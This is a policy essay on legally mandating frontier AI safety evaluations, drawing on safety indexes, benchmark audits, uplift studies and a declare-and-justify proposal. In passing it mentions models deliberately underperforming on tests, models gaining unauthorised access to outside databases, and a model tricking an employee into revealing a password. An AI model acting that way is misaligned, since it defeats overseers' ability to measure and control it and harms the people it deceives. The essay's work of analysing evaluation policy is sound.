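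*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and listed testing before release among the subjects outsiders lack information about.

However, if developers understand their models much better than a regulator does, they are probably also better at choosing how to test them, which counts against letting officials design the tests. The information gap is instead a good reason to make developers reveal what they know. A government can narrow the gap by employing its own testers, as Britain does, but Britain's AI Security Institute still needs companies to give it access to their models.

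### Comparing one model with another

Suppose one developer gives its model ten attempts to break into a simulated network, and another gives its model two attempts at a different network. A buyer or an official can't tell from the published scores which model is more dangerous. Developers who choose their own tests have little reason to coordinate, so someone else has to set a common test.

This is the only one of the five arguments that leads directly to prescribed evaluations, but comparable results are harder to get than they seem. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, says the institute had to decide how much time to spend drawing out each model's abilities, and acknowledges that this decision affects how well its results can be compared. Using the same prompts and tools for every model doesn't solve this, because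 those that suit one model may hold another back. Comparison also doesn't strictly require developers to run the tests. A public institute could run the same tests on every model if every developer gave it access.

### Warning in time

Incident reports reach a government after something has gone wrong. Some harms from AI could be irreversible, as Bommasani and colleagues accept. If a test can expose a dangerous ability before attackers use it, a government needs the result before release, and it can't count on every developer to share it voluntarily.

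The US government intervened late in the case of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The model was the safeguarded successor to Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Within days of the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. If evaluation results had been required before launch, the dispute might have happened before any customers were using the model. The requirement might also have made no difference, if officials had already seen test results and interpreted them differently from Anthropic.

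An evaluation can give warning of a dangerous capability even if it isn't good enough to show that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute doesn't treat evaluations as certificates of safety, but it values them for keeping governments informed and prepared. A model that takes over a simulated network has demonstrated the ability, whereas one that fails may have had poor tools or too little time. The need for warning is therefore a much stronger argument for early reporting of results than for a pass mark.

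### What developers did without a mandate

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven reviewers assessed nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Developer | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade and score, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
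|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

The grade most relevant to evaluation mandates is risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift studies and outside testing. OpenAI ranked first in this category for its broad set of evaluations and its work with several external testers. So some developers do serious testing when no law spells out how, although the best of them earned only a C+.

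Lower-ranked developers fell much further short. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework. xAI had one, but reported no data on whether its models could carry out AI research and had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. The top-ranked developers had gaps too. The index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model inside the company before broad internal use, rather than afterwards, and stop its leadership from overriding its safety advisory group. Reviewers couldn't establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

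These grades also cover matters such as military contracts and whistleblowing, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a developer can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's outlook. The four companies that didn't return the institute's questionnaire (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) also have the four lowest scores. Some may test more than they disclose, which would weaken the case for requiring them to test but strengthen the case for requiring them to publish.

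Companies were not acting purely voluntarily during these two years, either. Five published new or fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that even a loosely worded law has some effect. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, which has the clearest duty to evaluate. But the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could enforce that duty, so the result is weak evidence of how well an enforced mandate would work.

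The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes that comparable scores will put pressure on companies' reputations and offset the pull of competition. Between the winter and summer editions of its index, four grades fell and only Meta's rose. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) had reported that Meta was among the worst performers on existential safety in the previous edition. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the index as a sign that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had anything durable to replace it. That seems right about pledges to pause, but a fairer reading of the testing itself is that a few companies do a lot and several show almost none.

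### The case against a mandate

People can oppose mandates without believing that frontier models are safe, because they may doubt that the law can produce good testing. Bommasani and colleagues refer to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". The AI Security Institute, which had already built one of the world's largest evaluation teams, wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out a model's abilities nearly as well as a motivated attacker would. If specialists can't do this reliably, a statute won't enable an ordinary compliance team to do it. An official test might even leave people worse off by persuading customers that a model had been properly checked when it hadn't.

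A prescribed test may also entrench the wrong measure. The AI Security Institute describes three tiers of testing: automated tests that run within a few days, a standard tier that adds human effort and takes one to two weeks, and a tier that takes several weeks and adds expert attackers and sometimes uplift studies. Legislators who want a uniform rule will be most drawn to the automated tier because it is cheap and easy to repeat, but the institute trusts its results least. Once such a test becomes law, auditors build their businesses on it and developers plan their releases around it, which makes it hard to replace. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the history of the internet, where early design decisions shaped policy long afterwards.

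Requiring evaluations could also encourage developers to do only the minimum. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, concluded in guidelines for policymakers that this is more likely when organisations carry out an assessment only to meet a legal requirement. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who worked on the guidelines, told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. A company whose researchers now look for unfamiliar dangers might give the job to its lawyers, who would reasonably do only what the rule requires.

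Bauer-Kahan expects the opposite, that strong legal requirements will prevent testing for show. Each prediction could be true of different companies. OpenAI already tests broadly, so a low legal minimum could weaken its testing. That risk is much smaller for a company with an F for risk assessment.

The science of evaluation is still immature, which is a strong reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety. It is a weaker objection to requiring developers to run tests and report the results, because weak evidence about a dangerous model is usually better than none, as long as nobody mistakes it for strong evidence. The AI Security Institute itself saw independent evaluation as critical to encouraging companies to do their best on safety.

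### Trust but verify

Opponents can also propose disclosure in place of a mandate. It might generate the evidence legislators need at lower cost, because companies would report on tests they had designed for themselves. The most developed version of this idea is "trust but verify", from the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Governor Newsom requested that report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models. The report endorsed no particular legislation and recommended "evidence-generating policy": publication requirements, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harms after release.

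Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, describe an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. The "trust but verify" design behind California's SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies disclose information and public bodies check it.

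SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Before such a company releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a summary of the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results. It must also provide summaries of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

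The approach has an advantage over an early mandate because it lets officials watch several companies try different methods before they commit the law to one. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, points out that California's act holds companies to their own commitments without giving the state a systematic way to check them. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The memo quotes Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

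Ziosi and colleagues record that during the act's first year, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They still regard the act as a critical first step, with stronger evaluation to follow. Eight days after they published, Newsom presented his plan for compulsory independent testing. Supporters of "trust but verify" and supporters of mandates therefore disagree more about how much evidence should come first than about where the law should end up. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report and contributed to the 2026 one, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the 2026 report, has since joined OpenAI. Their moves don't refute the advice to begin by trusting companies, but they are relevant when weighing it.

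### Public opinion

Americans support compulsory testing by large margins. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) polled 1,601 adults in California in June and July 2025 and found that respondents wanted government to require safety tests of the most advanced systems and a detailed plan for preventing harm. Jefferson Public Radio reports that by the spring of 2026, roughly three in four Californians favoured required testing in a later Carnegie survey. Both surveys came before the July attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain the results.

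Claims Journal reports that in a national Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September 2026, a vast majority favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 74% distrusted the companies' leaders. In a national survey of 2,051 adults that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own. They wanted companies and government to share the job.

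Support is much weaker when pollsters ask who should decide. In a June poll of 1,690 adults by Verasight (2026), a survey firm, 89% wanted companies to publish the results of all internal safety tests and 81% wanted the federal government to have the power to block risky systems. Only 49% thought the government, rather than the companies, should have the final say on safety standards. In the same poll, 69% supported making AI firms give half their stock to a public fund, which suggests that respondents will agree to quite drastic measures when pollsters describe them in a sentence.

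These figures show that a legislator who votes for a mandate is unlikely to upset many voters, but they aren't evidence that a mandate would work. Few respondents can have had a view on whether tests on a simulated network predict real attacks, and the polls didn't mention the costs.

### The harder case for prescribed evaluations

A legislator can justify requiring some evaluation if three fairly modest conditions hold. Testing must reveal something useful, some developers must be unlikely to test or share the results voluntarily, and the cost must be bearable. The 2026 index supports the second condition well, at least for developers in the lower half of its table. The third is plausible because a few rich companies build most frontier models.

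Evidence that companies behave badly may give a regulator good reason to distrust a developer such as xAI, but it doesn't show that a particular test is worth requiring. The test's score must track the danger, and the regulator must be able to replace the test when it stops doing so. The gain from comparable scores must also outweigh what developers would have learned by spending the same effort on tests fitted to their own models.

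The worry that companies will do only what the law demands actually gives legislators a reason to spell out a minimum worth meeting, because a vague duty would lead to vague testing. They could limit the risk of entrenching a poor test by requiring every developer to run a small common set of tests and also to investigate dangers the set doesn't cover, using methods it could defend to the regulator. A poorly chosen common test would then waste some time, but developers would still be looking for other dangers. It would do more harm if officials treated a good score on it as permission to release the model.

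## What must an evaluation be able to show before a law relies on it?

If a company runs a weak test for its own purposes, its engineers can distrust an odd score and try again. A law attaches consequences to the score. Officials may keep a model off the market because of it, or decide that they needn't worry, and a developer that dislikes the result may contest it in court. To carry that weight, a test should meet six conditions:

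1. Its score rises and falls with the danger it stands for, and not just with skill at the test. This is validity.
2. A second competent tester who follows the same instructions gets nearly the same result.
3. The testers try at least as hard to draw out the ability as the people who might misuse it.
4. The questions have answers, and the grading accepts right ones and rejects wrong ones.
5. The test can still tell models apart when the rule that requires it takes effect.
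6. At least one possible result would make officials do something they would not otherwise have done.

A law that only requires developers to publish scores can use an evaluation that is somewhat weak on every criterion, because readers can discount a poor test. A law that makes release depend on the score needs a much stronger evaluation, because officials have to act on the score as if it were accurate.

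### What a clean result is worth

A test that finds no dangerous ability is weaker evidence than a test that finds one, because the testers may not have tried hard enough.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 new models have a dangerous ability, and a test clears 90% of the 800 safe models, or 720. If the test detects 70% of the dangerous models, it also clears the other 60, so about 8% of the 780 cleared models are dangerous. If it detects 95%, it clears only ten dangerous models, and they make up about 1.4% of the 730 cleared.

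In general, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*], where *p* is the chance before the test that the model is dangerous, *d* is the share of dangerous models that the test detects, and *c* is the share of safe models that it clears. In the table, *c* is always 90%.

| Chance of danger before the test | Dangerous models detected | Chance of danger if cleared | Chance of danger if flagged |
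|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 8% | 64% |
| 20% | 95% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 25% | 88% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 90% |

When an evaluation gets better at detecting dangerous models, passing it becomes far more reassuring, but failing it means almost the same as before. As models improve, passing the same evaluation becomes less reassuring, because a model is more likely to be dangerous to begin with.

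A positive result doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, since the test flags 80 safe models in this example. A safe model might succeed at the test's tasks because it has memorised the answers, or because the simulation is easier than a real target.

Whether a test can change a decision also depends on how much risk the regulator will accept. Suppose a regulator will block any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, and puts the chance at 20% before testing. The test that detects 70% can't change its decision, because it would block the model whatever the result. The test that detects 95% could let a model through. A regulator willing to accept 25% would release the model untested, so only an alarm could change its decision. Legislators therefore need some idea of the risk they will accept before they can tell whether a test is good enough.

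These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the real detection rate of any test for dangerous abilities, because measuring it would require a set of models already known from other evidence to be dangerous.

### How hard the testers tried

Repeating a test helps detect more dangerous models only when the misses are due to chance. If a test misses 30% of dangerous models by chance, running it twice would reduce the misses to 9%. But if it misses a model because the testers left out a necessary tool, it will miss that model every time.

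FrontierMath, a set of difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, gives some evidence on both points. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Greg Burnham describes running GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. It solved 29% of them in a single run and 46% at least once across all 32. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Burnham then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

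ChatGPT Agent, however, solved 14 problems that no other system had. Burnham thinks this is probably because it was the only system in the comparison that could search the web. If he is right, testing a system without one tool can miss abilities that hundreds of extra attempts would not reveal. The token limit matters too. GPT-5 scored 25% under Epoch AI's usual limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens.

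Whether a law should use the 29% or the 46% depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry in private needs to succeed only once, but one whose first mistake would set off an alarm needs a model that works reliably.

Outsiders often can't tell how hard a developer tried to elicit a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute compared developers' elicitation practices and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several techniques. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported rewriting prompts after studying failures. For its tests on weapons of mass destruction, it also reported using "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at cyber tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at its hacking challenges and also used helpful-only versions, but did not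 specify which tests used them.

The institute found no mention of any elicitation technique for the models it checked from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Some of these companies may have tested harder than they disclosed, but a regulator can't assume so, and a clean result means much less if the testing was weak. If a test detects only 30% of dangerous models, a clean result would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 16%.

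### Getting the same answer twice

To repeat a test, a second tester has to know exactly what the first one did. Carro and colleagues list what to record, including the model's version, its settings, the tools it could use, its token or query budget and whether the tester reached it through a chat window or directly. They also ask for statistical analysis to separate real differences from chance. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* warns that even the spacing of text in a prompt can shift some models' scores considerably.

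Epoch AI and OpenAI got different scores for OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. Epoch AI could not be sure which, because it had no part in OpenAI's runs. Careful testers also make mistakes. Burnham meant to run GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting, but a bug in Epoch AI's software ran it at "medium".

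Small tests add another kind of uncertainty. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, originally had 48 private problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20. Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant. If a law had set a limit of 40%, the model would have been under it on the first set of problems and over it on the second.

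*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) shows that a tighter procedure is possible. It tested five AI systems on the same 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was right. Few tests of dangerous abilities can be scored this cleanly, because no program can check whether, for example, a plan to release a pathogen would work.

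### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified, a coding test of 500 problems, had more checking than most tests. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model writes a fix, and hidden automatic checks test whether the fix works. Before OpenAI published the set in August 2024, engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three assigned to each.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found that at least 59.4% were faulty. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because these were problems models struggled with, but the faulty ones alone make up about 16% of its 500 problems. One problem's checks required a function called "get_annotation",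 a name the task description never gave, so a model could fix the bug properly and still fail.

The answers had also leaked into the models' training data. In OpenAI's tests, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and official fix from the problem's ID alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because its training data included details that the descriptions left out.

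OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI's AI-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks, and its panel of engineers counted 249. An independent audit, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

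The faults in SWE-bench Pro distort scores in both directions, because some checks reject correct fixes and others pass incomplete ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had adopted the test to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

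In a test for dangerous abilities, lax grading and leaked answers can make a model look more capable than it is, which may delay the release of a safe one. Overly strict grading hides real ability, so the regulator may clear a model it should have stopped.

Keeping a test private protects it from leaks but not from errors. In October 2025, Burnham cautiously estimated FrontierMath's error rate at 10%. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the 12 June correction addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

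*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the correction raised every model's score but left the rankings much the same. This would have only slightly affected a law that used the old test to compare models, but a law with a fixed pass mark would have held every model to the wrong threshold.

I would not assume that tests for dangerous abilities in hacking or biology are better made than tests of mathematics and coding, though they could be. Answers in mathematics and coding are unusually easy to check, and several groups had the chance to look for faults in those tests. A developer's confidential test for dangerous abilities may never get that scrutiny.

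### How long a test lasts

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* cites a rule of thumb from Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a benchmark when it is released. Tier 4 of FrontierMath met that standard when Epoch AI launched it on 11 July 2025, with a best score of about 5%. At the time, Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

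GPT-5 Pro then set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of its nearest rival, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected set in June 2026. By 12 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that every earlier model had failed. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it is so easy for the best models that it can't distinguish between them.

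The hardest tier, Tier 4, had lasted 14 months. The EU could not enforce the AI Act's duty to evaluate until about two years after adopting the Act. If the Act had named a test as hard as Tier 4 when it was adopted, the test would probably have become too easy to be useful before the Commission could fine anyone for skipping it. SWE-bench Pro became easy even faster, with the best score rising from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

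A test for dangerous abilities can still give correct warnings after it saturates, such as when every new model can take over a simulated network. But it no longer shows which model is most dangerous, and a release gate based on it would block them all. Officials would then have to enforce a ban they may never have intended, raise the limit, or find a harder test.

Harder tests lose some of what makes a test convenient for regulators. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises Burnham's advice from May 2026 that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four things: using only text, taking little time, being easy to grade, and covering work at which human experts still beat the models. An official who wants the same cheap test for every developer would want to keep the first three. If the test gives up the fourth, testers are left with problems that people can't solve either, and they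 need some other way to check the answers.

### Declaring the assumptions

A law could require developers to state openly the assumptions behind their tests. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit, proposes that developers list the assumptions behind any safety claim that rests on evaluations, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts. The lists would be public unless publishing them gave attackers useful ideas.

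The paper identifies three assumptions about existing models and seven about future ones. Developers need the seven if they rely on "precursor" abilities, which are simpler and should appear before the dangerous ones. The table combines two of the seven, which repeat earlier assumptions for precursor abilities.

| Assumption | Can developers justify it, according to Barnett and Thiergart? |
|---|---|
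| *Existing models* | |
| Testers have considered every way the model could cause harm | Perhaps for misuse by people; much harder for a model acting on its own |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task | Potentially for misuse; unclear how for a model acting on its own |
| Testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps for misuse; currently unclear how for a model acting on its own |
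| *Future models* | |
| Testers have considered the dangers of the next generation | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for a model acting on its own |
| The tests for early signs are valid and draw out enough ability | The same difficulties as for existing models |
| The early signs must appear before the dangerous ability | Not rigorously at present |
| There is enough of a gap between the two for testers to notice | No |
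| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers have to report it honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | Evaluators have no track record yet |

To rule out misuse, testers need to be at least as resourceful as likely attackers. The law can help by giving them better access. For example, they could work with a model that hasn't been trained to refuse and adjust it further, while the public gets only a monitored service. To rule out harm by a model acting on its own, testers would have to get close to finding the true limit of its abilities. The model might use methods that no human would think of, or deliberately underperform in the test.

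Barnett and Thiergart conclude that regulation could halt development, and some deployments, if tests reveal too great a danger or if a developer fails to justify the assumptions behind its tests. For high-risk systems, they say these assumptions should hold "with very high probability". They still want developers to run tests that rely on doubtful assumptions, because the results can be informative, but they don't want developers to cite those results as evidence of safety.

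If regulators strictly applied this requirement to models that might act on their own, they would have to stop frontier development now, since Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can yet supply some of the justifications. People who want developers to bear the burden of proof may welcome that. But for this class of danger, a developer's list would then serve little purpose, because officials would know their decision before reading it, and a legislature that wants a moratorium can debate one directly.

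Another objection is that the standard is too high, since a test can be useful without catching every dangerous model. In the earlier example, 95% detection reduced the chance of danger from 20% to 1.4%. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm. It may be acceptable for a model that could help deface websites but unacceptable for one that could help start a pandemic.

Developers can also argue that a model is safe without showing that it lacks a dangerous ability. They might keep the model in a secure facility, restrict who can use it or monitor what it does. A regulator would want to see the assumptions behind these protections tested, but a project that has them shouldn't automatically end because its developer can't show that the model lacks the ability.

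Requiring the declaration is easier to defend than the halt. It would put little burden on a developer, and it would have made the five silent companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison explain how hard they had tried. For a network attack test like the AI Security Institute's, a developer might have to state that no attacker would spend more than 100 million tokens on an attempt, which an outsider could check against the price of tokens. The developer might also have to state that a model that can't break into the network step by step can't get in at all. A security expert could reply that the model might trick an employee into giving up a password.

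## Which kinds of evaluation are ready to be required?

Among tests for catastrophic dangers, only simulated network attacks are ready for a regulator to prescribe. The regulator must replace them often and must not treat a model's failure to complete an attack as proof that the model is safe. Narrow tests for social bias are also ready, though they address a different kind of harm. For most other dangers, a law can sensibly require developers to test but can't yet specify how.

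A type of evaluation is ready to be required as a specific test if officials could set the method and learn something from comparing the scores. It is ready only for a general duty to test if skilled testers can learn something useful from it, but only by making choices that no rule can settle in advance. It is not ready to be required if the results would arrive too late, or be too ambiguous, for officials to act on.

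### What the standard benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, would be the easiest tests to require because developers already run them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well these benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The study chose five widely used sets from the published reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit false statements. CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, and Big Bench Hard tests difficult reasoning. The study also included Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set written by experts, to see whether it covered the risks better, and left out tests of pure coding or mathematics.

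The six sets hold 194,955 questions. The researchers sorted them by the 13 capabilities and nine propensities that, by their reading of the Code, developers should consider. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, marking everything each question tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Gemini then labelled the whole collection.

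| Capability or propensity | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up ("hallucinate") | More than 100,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Unreliable performance | About 36,000 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Power-seeking or harmful resistance | 15 |
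| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding or clashing with other AI models | 0 |

MMLU alone supplies most of the questions, so the researchers also averaged across the six sets, and the imbalance remained. On average, 61.6% of a set's relevant questions were about hallucination and 31.2% were about unreliability, with some questions counted under both.

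They then grouped the categories under the Code's four main risks. By this count, 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to weapons of mass destruction, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. The first figure overstates the coverage of manipulation, because it includes every question about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

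The number of questions doesn't measure their quality. Most of the "hallucination" questions come from MMLU, and Gemini treated wrong answers to these exam questions as made-up facts. TruthfulQA contributes only 738 questions, but they are designed to catch a model repeating popular falsehoods. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment ask about ethical theories, which a model could know thoroughly without following them.

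Counting questions is also a poor way to compare tests. A simulated attack on a company network would count as one question, yet it could reveal more about a model's hacking ability than thousands of multiple-choice questions.

The zeros depend partly on which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. Their survey lists SecureBio's biology tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic use, but their collection leaves these out. It also excludes the confidential testing that outside groups do for developers. So the study doesn't show that nobody tests for self-replication or automated research. Prandi and colleagues reply that they set out to examine evidence companies commonly make public, and that labelling errors can't explain gaps this large.

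The evidence from Prandi and colleagues does support the narrower conclusion that if a law let developers comply by reporting scores on these benchmarks, they could submit thousands of results without testing the dangers that prompted it. The researchers propose either one large benchmark built around the Code's categories or a set of specialised tests for the worst gaps. Specialised tests have since progressed the most, though very unevenly.

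### Hazardous knowledge

Specialised question sets test whether a model can explain, plan or troubleshoot work that could contribute to a weapon. Experts write the questions, and software can mark the answers. The AI Security Institute uses language models to grade open-ended answers against experts' marking schemes, and calibrates the grading against human scores.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used such questions to measure how much AI helps beginners. With a model's help, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The model made no clear difference on one long virology exercise, where beginners scored 0.58 without it and 0.53 with it.

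An effect this large is easy to detect, and the test is cheap to repeat. But the test only detects better answers on a computer. The AI Security Institute uses automated tests to decide what to examine more closely with expert attackers and human studies.

Many of these questions are also too easy for the best models. By December 2025, AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that matched an expert, officials could predict the result for every frontier model without running the test. The test would be more informative for smaller models that are catching up. For frontier models, these question sets are ready only for a general duty, as a quick check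 that leads to better tests.

### Help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, and not only answer questions about it. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

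The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are about as consistent with AI cutting beginners' success rate by three-quarters as with AI more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, far more than did. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

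Other results favoured AI. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and the group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

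Hong and colleagues' study gives people who worry about AI and biology evidence of faster progress, but sceptics can cite its completion rates. The British government's December 2025 summary described AI as helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do, which is hard to reconcile with the study's main result. The difference may come from the tasks involved. The study's participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

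The trial resembles the real danger more closely than any set of questions does, so it is valuable for checking what cheaper, faster tests miss. But it is not ready to be required for every model. Participants finished in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, so officials would have waited half a year for a result too vague to decide whether a model should be released. A government could instead fund a large trial every year or two and use it to calibrate the faster tests.

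### Simulated network attacks

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level problems in a suite of 95 short hacking tasks from the AI Security Institute (AISI), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by mid-May 2026 both models were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in a limited version of the suite.

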